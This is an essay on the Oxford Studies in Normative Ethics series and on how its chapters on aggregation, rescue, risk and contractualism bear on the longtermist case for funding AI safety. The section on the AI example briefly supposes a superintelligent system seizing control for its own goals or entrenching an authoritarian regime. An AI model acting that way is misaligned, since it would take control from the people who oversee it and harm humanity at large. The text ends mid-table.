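# Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics and the longtermist case for reducing existential risk

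## The series and the longtermist argument it bears on

*Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics* is an annual book of new papers in moral theory. Mark Timmons, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, edits it, and Oxford University Press has published it since 2011. Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right, which outcomes are good and why. The series publishes consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, and their opponents. These opponents include deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good; virtue ethicists, who start from good character; and contractualists, who think an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject the principles that allow it.

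Some disputes in the series bear on how much people today should spend on protecting those who will live centuries from now. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. Longtermists use it to argue for work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, and they count advanced AI among the main sources of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view in detail in *The case for strong longtermism*. They rely on assumptions about adding up benefits, about risk and about future people that contributors to the series also debate, usually without mentioning the far future. A longtermist who cites a chapter is using it directly, but a shared subject is weaker evidence of influence because both sides may have drawn on the same older idea.

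### From workshop to volume

Timmons introduced the first volume by describing its purpose as publishing "some of the best contemporary work" in ethical theory. Birondo, who quotes the line in *Book review* (2014), thought it more accurate than the back cover's promise of original contributions on a wide range of moral issues.

Most of the series' papers start as talks at the Arizona Workshop in Normative Ethics, which Timmons hosts in Tucson each January. The Freedom Center, the Arizona institute that helps fund the workshop, says in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics* that most of the workshop's papers appear in the series after revision. In the call for the 2015 meeting, *Sixth Annual Arizona Workshop in Normative Ethical Theory*, Timmons asked for abstracts of two or three pages. A programme committee chose among them, and nobody who had presented in the previous two years could apply.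 That year's keynote speakers, Stephen Darwall, David Schmidtz and Susan Wolf, all have chapters in volume 6. In a review of that volume, *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, Lancaster-Thomas identifies its twelve papers as the workshop's programme. Staples, in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics, Volume 7*, traces all thirteen essays in volume 7 to the 2016 meeting.

The call also asked authors to avoid metaethics, political philosophy and applied ethics as far as possible. This would presumably exclude a paper on how governments should regulate AI, but it clearly allows one on whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. The subjects of the chapters therefore reflect this restriction as well as the interests of moral philosophers.

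Library catalogues date Timmons's *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics, Volume 1* to 2011, but the University of Arizona's record gives January 2012. The latest volume is the sixteenth, from 2026. In advance listings, the Estonian bookseller Kriso gave its publication date as 11 June and the American seller BiggerBooks gave 21 August. The *17th Annual Arizona Workshop in Normative Ethics* took place in January 2026.

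### What the chapters are about

Consequentialism, duty and supererogation (doing more good than duty requires) are prominent among the topics Timmons (2012) lists for the first volume of *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*. Volume 15 (Timmons, 2025) emphasizes how people judge and treat one another, with chapters on blame, respect, perspective-taking and responsibility for ideological beliefs.

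The rough count below sorts 67 chapters by title or topic. It covers every chapter in volumes 1, 5, 6, 15 and 16, and the first nine in volume 14.

| Subject | Chapters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right action, theories of it, and particular duties | 26 | promising, gratitude, partiality |
| Character, motive, blame and love | 24 | hypocrisy, forgiveness, authenticity |
| Moral reasoning and explanation | 9 | conceptual engineering |
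| Value and well-being | 8 | the narrative shape of a life |

Many chapters could go in two rows, so the totals might easily shift by three or four. However they are sorted, only a handful address questions close to the longtermist's. In volume 1, Holly Smith writes about the moral force of reasonable beliefs. In volume 5 (2015), Julia Nefsky writes about collective harm, in which many acts together do damage although each seems to make no difference. Volume 14 (2024) includes "Prudence, Beneficence, and Time", and Douglas Portmore's "Time and the Duty of Beneficence" is in volume 16. Other volumes contain chapters on saving the greater number, risk and moral uncertainty, and well-being and future people.

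Only one of the 67 titles and topics mentions longtermism, Caleb Perl's "No Convergence on Longtermism" in Timmons's volume 16 (2026), and none mentions extinction or AI. Chapter titles from volumes 7 to 13 don't use any of these three words either. Judging by its titles, the series has for most of its history dealt with the assumptions behind longtermism rather than the view itself.

The workshop's range is slightly wider than the titles suggest, and includes population ethics, the study of how to judge choices that affect who will exist and how many. PhilEvents' programme for the *Fourth Annual Arizona Workshop in Normative Ethical Theory*, held in January 2013, lists a talk by David Boonin on Derek Parfit's defence of the No Difference View. On that view, it makes no moral difference whether a choice makes particular people worse off or causes worse-off people to be born in place of better-off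 people.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill begin with a claim about value. In the most important decisions people face today, they hold, an option can come close to the best overall only if it also comes close to the best for the far future, and any such option does much more good there than in the near future. "Far future" means everything after some distant date, say a hundred years from now. They judge options by what the chooser has reason to expect, since nobody can know how things will actually turn out. Their main case is a society deciding how to spend money, and the moral core of the argument comes down to four premises:

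1. The future may hold vast numbers of people.
2. Their interests count as much as ours do.
3. Benefits to different people add up.
4. A small change in the probability of an outcome counts in proportion.

Greaves and MacAskill start their estimates of the number of future people from benchmarks. Mammalian species last between half a million and six million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for about a billion. Ten billion people per century for a million years makes 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future lives. The figure rises to 10²⁷ if humanity settles the solar system and to 10⁴⁵ if digital minds settle the galaxy. The argument depends on the expected number of future lives, which averages over all these possibilities according to their probability, so large possibilities dominate it. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the 10¹⁴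 figure by a hundred. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They also run the argument on a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

The claim that future interests count equally rules out what economists call pure time preference, caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from it in a hundred. Most readers will save the two. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the longtermist argument fails with even a modest discount rate, because at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now has about one twenty-thousandth of the weight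 of a life today.

Aggregation is adding up benefits or harms to different people to decide what to do. Greaves and MacAskill use the simplest method, valuing an outcome by the total well-being in it. They handle uncertainty with expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Likewise, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives has the same expected value as saving a thousand for certain.

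These premises support the longtermist conclusion only if people can predictably affect the far future, and the effects of most acts presumably fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that tends to last for a very long time once it comes about. Greaves and colleagues compare it to a hole on a windy putting green, where the ball rolls about until it drops in and then stays there. Extinction is such a state. Rule by an artificial superintelligence might be another, since software can copy itself and doesn't have to die. So anyone who can change the odds of ending up in one persistent state rather than another has an effect that doesn't fade.

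### The AI example

Greaves and MacAskill use as their comparison antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They ignore any long-run effects of the bednets.

For AI, they consider two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a superintelligent system seizes control in pursuit of its own goals. In the other, an authoritarian ruler uses such a system to take over the world and then makes the regime's ideology permanent. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5%, and take 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. This would lower the 0.1% risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Since $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, each $100 lowers the risk by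 one in a trillion. Multiplying that by the expected number of future lives gives the first column below. The other two columns use the same paper's estimates for pandemic preparedness and further asteroid detection.

| Expected future lives | AI safety, lives per $100 | Pandemics, lives per $100 | Asteroids, lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
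| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

All three outperform the bednets on the main and low estimates, but only AI does on the restricted estimate, by a factor of 4,000. For a reader who puts no weight on space settlement or digital minds, the longtermist case therefore depends on AI.

The evidence for AI safety is also the weakest of the three. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. A survey supports their 0.1% figure for the risk, with a wide margin, but the 1% of it that they assume $1 billion would remove is their own judgment. On the restricted estimate, if the risk were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives, and bednets would win. They call that combination unreasonable. But even a less extreme combination would bring the two options level, as long as the product of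 the two figures was 4,000 times smaller than theirs. One example is a risk of 0.1%, of which $1 billion removes 0.00025%. That may still be too pessimistic about AI safety research, but nobody has measured how much risk the research removes.

The figures are also dated. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill identified only one major foundation with a focus on AI risk, spending under $30 million a year, and they describe this neglect as crucial to their argument. If spending has grown since, an additional $100 should reduce the risk by less.

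### From better outcomes to duties

The argument so far concerns which options are best, but many moral theories deny that people must always do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, doing the best thing breaks no serious moral prohibition, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They argue that giving to AI safety instead of bednets meets these conditions, at least for someone who had already decided to give the money away. They think any plausible non-consequentialist theory will be sensitive to stakes in this way. The abstract on MacAskill's *Research* page, which lists the published version of the paper under August 2025, presents the case as quite robust to different views in population ethics and on adding up benefits across people. Perl's title suggests that moral theories do not agree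 in this way.

Contractualists are the most obvious opponents of the argument, because they ask what one could say to each individual affected and may refuse to let small benefits to many people add up. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that contractualism is in large part incompatible with longtermism. The debate over saving the greater number therefore bears on the third premise, that benefits add up. Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small benefits has implausible implications. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made only a tiny difference to the prospects of any other person, and so does a voter today, yet sometimes people clearly ought to fight or vote. They concede in a footnote that neither case involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, whereas moving money away from bednets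 might. This is a large concession, because the objection rests largely on the strong claims of people who need help now.

Disputes about risk bear on the fourth premise. Suppose one option saves a thousand lives for certain and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value but will almost certainly save nobody. Greaves and MacAskill regard the worry about such gambles as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. In their AI example, $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance, which they point out is larger than many risks that people sensibly guard against, such as the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. For a donor with $10,000, the chance shrinks to one in ten billion, and they are less sure about that case. A related question is how much weight people who are uncertain which moral theory is true should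 give to premises they only half believe.

Population ethics raises questions about the second premise, and about how the third applies to people who may never exist. On some views, extinction leaves nobody worse off for missing a happy life, because the people who would have lived later are never born. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this could undercut the case for preventing extinction. They turn to AI partly for this reason, since a superintelligent ruler might govern a huge population for a very long time, and making those lives better is a benefit on nearly any view. The reply works for that scenario, but their 0.1% covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, including any in which humanity dies out and no conscious beings take its place. Someone who sees no loss in the absence of future people can't use the whole figure. They would have to estimate how much of the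 risk comes from futures that still have many people in them, and the paper gives no separate number for that.

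## Whether we ought to save the greater number

The longtermist premise that benefits to different people add up seems hardest to deny in a simple rescue case. Six people will die without a drug. Five of them each need a fifth of the supply, and the sixth needs all of it. Most people think the drug's owner ought to save the five. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?" and suggested flipping a coin.

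Moreno (2022) explains in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* that Taurek thought anyone who calls an outcome better should be able to say for whom. If we can save either five people or a sixth, saving the five is better for each of them and worse for the sixth, but there is nobody for whom five survivors are better than one. Grieving relatives don't change this, because even if 50 would mourn the five and only 10 the sixth, no single person would suffer the grief of 50.

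Consequentialists have an easy answer, since five lives are worth more than one. The question is harder for deontologists, who agree that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. They have to explain why the five outweigh the one in the drug case but not in the operating theatre. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon both tried, and critics accused them of implicitly adding up claims.

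*The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (2022) sets out a problem for Taurek's view too. Saving Ann is as good as saving Bob, and on Taurek's view saving Bob is as good as saving both Ann and Cal. It should follow that saving Ann is as good as saving both Ann and Cal. But saving both is clearly better, because Cal gains and nobody loses.

### Rights that other rights can outweigh

In *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, Kiesewetter (2023) argues that deontologists can defend a duty to save the five without adding up anyone's welfare. A pro tanto right counts in someone's favour, but stronger considerations can outweigh it. Suppose a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin to survive. On this view, the owner keeps the property right, and the hiker infringes it without doing wrong.

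Rights also compete with other reasons in an unusual way. Alan has promised to help Belma move house when someone invites him to the theatre. If he is conscientious, he won't weigh the play against the promise, and he won't start doing so on learning that a second, equally good play follows the first. Kiesewetter calls a reason like Alan's pre-emptive, meaning that it trumps certain other reasons instead of merely outweighing them. The argument about rescue then goes like this:

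1. Independent reasons for an act support it more strongly together than each does alone, unless something prevents this.
2. Rights can prevent it, because the pre-emptive reason that comes with a right stops certain weaker reasons from combining against it.
3. Everyone in the drug case has a pro tanto right to be saved.
4. A right cannot trump another right of the same kind and strength. Otherwise each would defeat the other, and two competitors can't both win.
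5. So the reasons for saving the five do combine, and together they are stronger than the reason for saving the one.
6. The rights of the five are therefore undefeated, and people must comply with undefeated rights.

The surgeon's case is different because the healthy patient's right not to be cut open trumps the reasons for saving the other patients, so those reasons never combine. The principle about combining reasons is modest and also applies to beliefs, since two independent sources usually support a claim better than one. Kiesewetter also avoids Véronique Munoz-Dardé's objection that having more reason to do something falls well short of having a duty to do it, because he derives the duty from rights.

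The premise most in need of support is that everyone has a right to be saved. Kiesewetter names Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson as opponents of this premise but postpones replying to them and to the objection that fairness requires a lottery.

### Saving the many without adding up lives

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can't Kant Count?*, reaches nearly the same verdict without letting the reasons to save some people outweigh the reasons to save others. In his example, a rower can take one stream to save two strangers or another stream to save a third. Kant held that things have a price but people have dignity, so choosing two people over one is not trading up in the way that exchanging cheap shoes for expensive ones is. Tenenbaum concludes that the value of saving two lives does not defeat the reason to save one. He also accepts a Pareto principle, on which anyone who can save A and B instead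 of only A, with almost no extra burden, should save both.

These two principles seem to leave the rower free to save Jeri, since Jeri isn't in the other boat. Tenenbaum avoids this result by asking what the rower knows, using an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Your house is on fire, and firefighters can save only one of two identical boxes. One holds a Fabergé egg and the other your wedding album. You can't rank the egg against the album, and if you knew which box held which, an extra $100 wouldn't settle the choice. But you don't know, and a $100 bill is lying next to Box B. Each box is equally likely to hold either treasure, so Box B gives you the same chances as Box A plus $100, and you should choose it. You might well have preferred Box A if you had known what was in it, but you can't act on a reason you don't have access to.

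Similarly, the rower can save someone down either stream, but can also save a second person by going down Larry and Mary's. The Pareto principle therefore applies, and the rower must save Larry and Mary.

This duty depends on the rower's ignorance, and it disappears once the rescuer's reason is to save a particular person. In one example, Sam is wading out to save baby Chris, who has just smiled at her, when a lifeguard phones to say that two babies are drowning in a nearby pond. Tenenbaum thinks Sam may carry on, though she would have had to go to the other pond if the call had come before she saw Chris. Kiesewetter's argument seems to imply that Sam must leave Chris to save the two babies, unless Chris has a stronger right than they do because Sam has already begun the rescue.

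Many readers will agree with Tenenbaum about Chris, but his explanation would apply equally if there were two million babies in the other pond. He concedes in a footnote that many people will balk at this, and that a Kantian who agrees with them must show how a large enough difference in numbers becomes a difference in kind. It is also unclear how well the rescuer has to know someone. A glimpse of Jeri in the distance isn't enough, but a doctor who had treated all six patients in the drug case for a week would apparently be free to save the one.

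### Whether lives can be compared at all

An earlier chapter threatens both of these proposals. In Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, an alien goblin shark is about to kill three people, and Helen can save either A or the pair B and C. She reasons that the three have equal value, so two of them have more value than one. Critics usually object to the addition. Walden objects to the claim that A, B and C have equal value, for the following reasons:

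1. To compare the value of two things is to accept that you would exchange one for the other under some conditions. Someone who calls myrrh ten times more valuable than frankincense, but steals only frankincense, is insincere or confused.
2. Thinking about an exchange presupposes that you could end up without the thing.
3. Some activities depend on particular people. If your nephew took your place on our sailing trip, it would no longer be our trip, so it makes no sense to ask whether Captain Bligh would be a better partner for it.
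4. Moral reasoning is an activity of this kind, because having an obligation means being answerable to particular people. If Helen wants to borrow Greg's car without asking, she is answerable to Greg, and a stand-in won't do.
5. So comparisons of people's value have no place in moral reasoning.

This would undermine Helen's sum, any argument for a coin flip that begins by giving the three people equal value, and the argument that C breaks a tie between A and B. Helen could fall back on a bare rule of treating everyone alike, but countless procedures satisfy that rule, so it doesn't tell her which to use. Walden rules out these arguments but leaves open what Helen should do.

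Kiesewetter has to compare the strength of different people's rights, and Walden thinks that if people's value is incomparable, then their claims on us probably are too. Kiesewetter replies to a version of this worry in a footnote. He argues that when two options are incomparable, a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice but a large one can, and that saving an extra life is a large improvement. This seems right for a choice between restaurants, where a free meal at one would settle it. But it doesn't answer Walden, who objects to making the comparison at all. It also wouldn't persuade a Kantian who held that nothing added to the rescue of another baby could defeat the reason to save Chris, a view Tenenbaum thinks a Kantian might hold.

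Tenenbaum is in a better position, because the rower never has to judge that Jeri and Larry are equal in value. The rower only notices that the same reason applies to both streams, namely that someone is there to save. But a rower who acts on a reason to save someone, whoever it is, treats people as interchangeable, and Walden insists that moral reasoning involves particular people.

But Walden's argument may prove too much. Helen is deciding who will die, so she has to think about outcomes in which A no longer exists. If her moral reasoning can't allow for A's absence when she compares values, it is hard to see how it can when she makes the decision. Walden considers a similar case, in which sailors discuss what to do if one of them dies of scurvy, and replies that they are actually planning a different, hypothetical voyage. Helen could presumably say the same about her comparison. If so,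 the weak point in Kiesewetter's argument is still the right to be saved.

Outside the series, Henning's *Numbers without aggregation* defends saving the greater number, with qualifications, on the grounds that the people at risk have claims to a say in the decision. This idea at least fits Walden's picture of them as participants in moral reasoning.

### Adding up reasons and adding up benefits

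Kiesewetter doesn't say how reasons combine, only that together they are usually stronger. Wedgwood, in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, argues in volume 12 that they combine by addition. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- Every reason for an act comes from a value, that is, some way in which the act is better than the alternatives. Fairness, promise-keeping and self-interest are examples.
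- Each value can be measured on a scale where differences mean something, as with degrees Celsius. The scales also cover uncertain prospects, using expected value and one shared set of probabilities.
- If every value favours two acts equally, there is equal reason for both. If every value favours act A at least as strongly as act B, and one favours it more, there is more reason for A.

From these Wedgwood derives a counterpart of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The total reason against an act A is a weighted sum:

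α₁m₁(A) + α₂m₂(A) + …

Here m₁(A) is how far A falls short of the best option on the first value, and α₁ is the weight of that value. Suppose you are choosing between two restaurants, one cheaper and the other with better food. The cheaper one falls short by 2 points on food, and the other falls short by 6 on price. If food and price have equal weight, there is more reason against the restaurant with better food, so you should go to the cheaper one. You should choose the better food only if food matters more than three times as much as price. Wedgwood thinks the weights come from the agent's own practical judgment, perhaps within limits.

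Wedgwood adds up the different values that bear on one person's choice, whereas utilitarians add up the amounts of one kind of goodness, such as happiness, that different people have. The theorem would hold whether or not the value of beneficence rises with each extra life saved, so a longtermist can't use it to show that benefits to future people add up.

The theorem would come closer to showing this if each person's survival counted as a separate value. The formula would then add across people, much as Harsanyi's did, and with equal weights five lives would outweigh one. But assigning equal weights seems to be the comparison that Walden rejects, and Wedgwood grants that some agents may be unable to give conflicting values definite weights.

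Even the addition of reasons is open to dispute. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that an additive model can handle cases where either of two factors is enough to require an act, or cases where both are needed, but not both kinds of case. Wedgwood allows the weights to change with the situation. This may answer Keeling's objection, but the more freely the weights change, the less the formula rules out.

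### When helping is optional

In these rescues, the rescuer gives up almost nothing by helping. Some philosophers think a reasonable morality can't demand too much, so people may sometimes decline to do the most good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*). *Agent-Relative Prerogatives and Suboptimal Beneficence* (Bader 2019) connects these permissions with helping in ways that do less good than one could.

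The philosopher Joe Horton gave a well-known example of the difficulty. Two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and you can save one or both, but you will lose your arms either way. It is permissible to save neither. But once you accept losing your arms, it seems wrong to save only one. This appears to imply that someone who won't save both should save neither, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the all or nothing problem, and an "All or Nothing" chapter in volume 14 returns to it.

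Tenenbaum thinks that someone who has already decided to give money away should choose the more effective of two malaria charities. But if one charity fights malaria and the other helps refugees, he finds it plausible that the donor does no wrong by choosing the less effective one. Bednets and AI safety seem to be different causes too. If Tenenbaum is right, a donor could accept every figure in the longtermist estimate and still permissibly buy bednets.

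### How much aggregation longtermism needs

Of the chapters by Kiesewetter, Tenenbaum, Walden and Wedgwood, Tenenbaum's comes closest to the longtermist debate, in its remarks on charity. None of the four lists a longtermist work in its references, although Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper is older than all of them except Walden's. Critics who test longtermism against views on aggregation draw on the same earlier literature as the chapters. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, cites Taurek, Kamm, Scanlon and Alex Voorhoeve, as does Kiesewetter. These shared citations are not evidence that the chapters influenced the critics.

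Moreno asks what happens to longtermism if, as Taurek thought, numbers never count. Her example is again the choice between malaria nets and AI safety research. Malaria will almost certainly kill people within the year, whereas a disaster caused by AI may never affect anyone alive now.

Moreno concludes that a strict refusal to aggregate probably doesn't support strong longtermism and points to the near or medium term instead. At first, rejecting aggregation seems to favour the long term over the nets, just as aggregation does. If only the strongest individual claim matters, then among trillions of future people there is probably someone who will face something worse than anyone faces today. But she thinks this argument fails once we consider how likely an intervention is to make a difference, and whether we judge it before or after we know whom it helped.

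Many philosophers who are wary of aggregation hold a less extreme view called limited aggregation, on which smaller claims can be added up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. In Heikkinen's examples, ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. Heikkinen also describes a case in which Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. If each treatment did a ten-thousandth as much good as saving a life, the foundation would do as much good as saving 100 lives, and unrestricted aggregation would favour it. Limited aggregation implies that Lisa should save the one person.

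Limited aggregation therefore counts against projects that would slightly improve life for vast numbers of future people but would mean losing lives today. It counts much less against preventing catastrophes. Someone who spends a lifetime under a permanent AI-backed tyranny loses something comparable to what a malaria victim loses, so such claims can be added up. As far as the size of the harm is concerned, longtermism does not need unrestricted aggregation.

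The low probabilities are harder to accommodate. If we discount each future person's claim by a probability like the one in 100,000 in Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, even a claim to life may become too weak to count against a death today. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that future people's claims are weak with or without this discount. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue against limited aggregation than to try to accommodate it.

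Kiesewetter's theory could be stricter still. If people who don't exist yet have no right to our help, a present person's right to be saved may stop our reasons to benefit them from combining, however many such people there are. Kiesewetter does allow for some weaker reasons that rights don't trump, and admits that very large numbers are a difficulty for the view. If future people do have a right to our help, and it is as strong as a present person's, the reasoning that favours the five in the drug case would favour them too. So a longtermist who adopts this defence of saving the greater number would first have to show that someone who may never be born can have a right to be saved.

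## How to act when outcomes or moral principles are uncertain

Even if future people have a right to our help, nobody who funds AI safety can know whether the money will help any of them. Most rescue cases avoid this difficulty by stipulating the outcome of each choice.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar gives the example of firefighters who burn off vegetation to protect a town. If the wind will turn that afternoon and blow the flames towards the houses, starting the fire is objectively wrong, meaning wrong given all the facts. But if the crew has no reason to expect the change, starting it may be subjectively permissible, meaning permissible given what they know.

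Lazar's *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility* (2019) compares two accounts of what makes an act subjectively permissible. The "verdicts" approach starts from judgments about whether the act would be objectively permissible in each situation the agent might be in, and discounts them by probability. "Minimise expected objective wrongness" is a rule of this kind. The "reasons" approach instead discounts the underlying objective reasons for and against the act. Lazar concludes that deontologists should prefer the reasons approach.

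Driving to the shops for chocolate, for example, carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, which would be objectively wrong, while staying at home carries no such chance. A rule of minimising expected wrongness therefore seems to forbid the trip. It ignores the driver's enjoyment, because a permissible act has zero wrongness however much good it does. The reasons approach lets the driver weigh that enjoyment against the tiny chance of a death. A defender of the verdicts approach could permit any act whose expected wrongness is low enough, but the threshold would surely depend on what the driver stands to gain, so the defender would have to consider reasons as well as verdicts.

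In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar agrees with standard decision theory that we can rank the reasons for and against our options, and that we should weight each reason in proportion to its probability. But he says deontologists needn't choose the option with the highest total, since they think people may sometimes do less than the best.

The second of these principles is very close to the longtermists' fourth premise, and here a deontologist defends it. Suppose the firefighters could ignore any possibility less likely than 1%, and the chance of a dangerous wind is 3%. They could divide dangerous winds by speed and direction into ten possibilities of 0.3% each and ignore them all. Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe because each particular scenario is improbable makes the same mistake. Lazar does find one rival theory promising, Lara Buchak's, which adds a separate factor for the agent's attitude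 to risk.

Lazar also argues against the kind of incomparability that Walden defends. Suppose the beauty of a national park could never be compared with an innocent life. Then saving the park couldn't outweigh even a 1% risk of killing someone. If it could, we could raise the risk until the two balanced, and we would have compared them. So the slightest chance of an incomparable loss would leave us unable to rank our options. Lazar calls such incomparability "infectious", a term he takes from a 2013 article by MacAskill, so a longtermist influenced a contributor to the series.

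Lazar pursues the project partly because of AI. Engineers build artificial agents on probability theory and decision theory, and he warns that without a deontological version of decision theory, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists". The earlier papers he names as sources for his approach all date from 2017 or 2018, so the remark is not evidence that the volume 9 chapter shaped his thinking about AI.

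Philosophers also dispute whether morality needs a subjective "ought". This dispute bears on Elinor Mason's account of subjective obligation in Timmons's *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics, Vol 7* (2017) and on work by Graham and Hicks in volume 11.

### Ex ante and ex post complaints

Contractualists have a further problem with risk, because they judge an act by the objections each affected person could raise. Suppose you can either save one person from certain death or spare each of a million people a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If the risks are independent and you save the one person, about ten of the million will die.

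Suppose you can save either one person from certain death or a million people who each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, ten of whom will die without your help. An ex ante complaint is a person's objection to an act, measured by the harm they might suffer, discounted by its probability. The one person's ex ante complaint is 100,000 times stronger than that of anyone in the million, so if the strongest complaint decides what you should do, you should save the one. An ex post complaint is measured by the harm that someone ends up suffering. Each of the ten who will die has as strong an ex post complaint as the one, so you should save the million on any view that lets equally strong complaints add up.

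Curran explains the difference between ex ante and ex post by how we pick people out. Ex ante, we use labels such as names, which refer to the same person however things turn out, while ex post we use labels such as "the person who would die if not treated", which can refer to different people depending on the outcome.

Each view has implausible implications in some cases. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) imagines a lottery that will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save those 800, whoever they turn out to be, or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. The ex ante view implies that we should save Ted, which Francis thinks is plainly false. This implication is even harder to accept if Ted would lose only a hand and the lottery will kill a trillion people out of a quintillion.

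The ex post view has trouble justifying some vaccinations. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious disease but gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand. Yet about a hundred children will die from the vaccine, and each will have a stronger complaint than any child who would merely have caught the disease.

Johann Frick, a defender of the ex ante view, accepts that it can't be the whole of morality. He suggests that reasons to promote well-being, separate from anyone's complaint, can decide the case in favour of the 800 New Yorkers. Francis replies that these reasons must not let headaches outweigh deaths either. If an account of these reasons meets that condition, it is unclear why we would still need to appeal to complaints.

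### Whether a risk belongs to an individual

Ex ante theorists can claim that their view suits contractualism. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists allow only personal reasons for rejecting a principle, not impersonal ones such as the overall value of an outcome. A risk to Ann looks like a personal reason because Ann bears it.

Jessica Fischer disputes this in her chapter in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics Volume 12*, edited by Timmons. The chapter's subtitle includes the claim that ex ante probabilities "aren't always individualistic". Fischer, who is at LMU, lists an earlier talk called "A Defense of Ex Ante Contractualism", so she knows the view's attractions.

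The example of the million people shows how a probability could fail to be individualistic. Suppose ten of them carry an undetected gene that will kill them, and the rest are safe. The 1 in 100,000 figure is then ten divided by a million, so it describes the group. Now add another million people without the gene, and suppose we can't tell them from the first million. Everyone's risk halves, and so does the strength of everyone's complaint. The ten who will die now have weaker complaints, although nothing about their condition has changed.

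*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a related difficulty about how we describe people. It defines a person's prospects by the decision-maker's probabilities and, drawing on the philosopher Gottlob Frege, argues that the idea of an act being better for everyone ex ante is not fully defined. Suppose we know that whoever drank from a certain well will die, and that Ann may have been the one who did. She faces a small risk of death when described as "Ann" but certain death when described as "the person who drank from the well", so her expected welfare depends on which description we use.

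The best reply is to measure complaints by objective chances, as Bastian Steuwer does. In a genuinely random lottery, each person has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, regardless of what anyone knows. In the gene case, the ten have full-strength complaints and the others have none, even if we can't tell who the ten are.

This seems to meet the objection, but it gives up much of what made the ex ante view distinctive, because it now agrees with the ex post view in the gene case. Donors would also have to guess how strong anyone's complaint is, because estimates of AI risk reflect our evidence and nobody knows the objective chances. Critics have continued to object to the version that uses evidence-based probabilities, most recently Ossenkopp (2026) in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*.

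### Curran's objection to longtermism

Curran argues that neither the ex ante nor the ex post view helps longtermists who doubt that small benefits add up, even though the ex post view gives victims of a future catastrophe very strong complaints. A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who are otherwise certain to die, or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country, which saves 50 lives in expectation.

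Ex ante, each citizen gains only a one-in-two-million chance of survival. Limited aggregation would allow these tiny claims to add up if they were relevant to the patients' claims, and Curran tests whether they are with a criterion based on Alex Voorhoeve's work. My claim is relevant to yours only if I would be allowed to let you suffer your harm to avoid mine. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road, and crossing carries a very small risk of killing him. Most people think he must cross, which implies that a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a near-certain one.

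But the test applies to one rescuer at a time, which may be its weakness. If 100 million people each had to take an independent one-in-two-million risk to save ten patients, about 50 of them would die. It is much less obvious that we could require that of them.

The ex post half of the argument depends on catastrophes affecting everyone at once. The example of the million people shows the difference this makes.

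| Risk to the million | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Ex post complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate risks | 10 | Over 99.99% | About ten, at nearly full strength |
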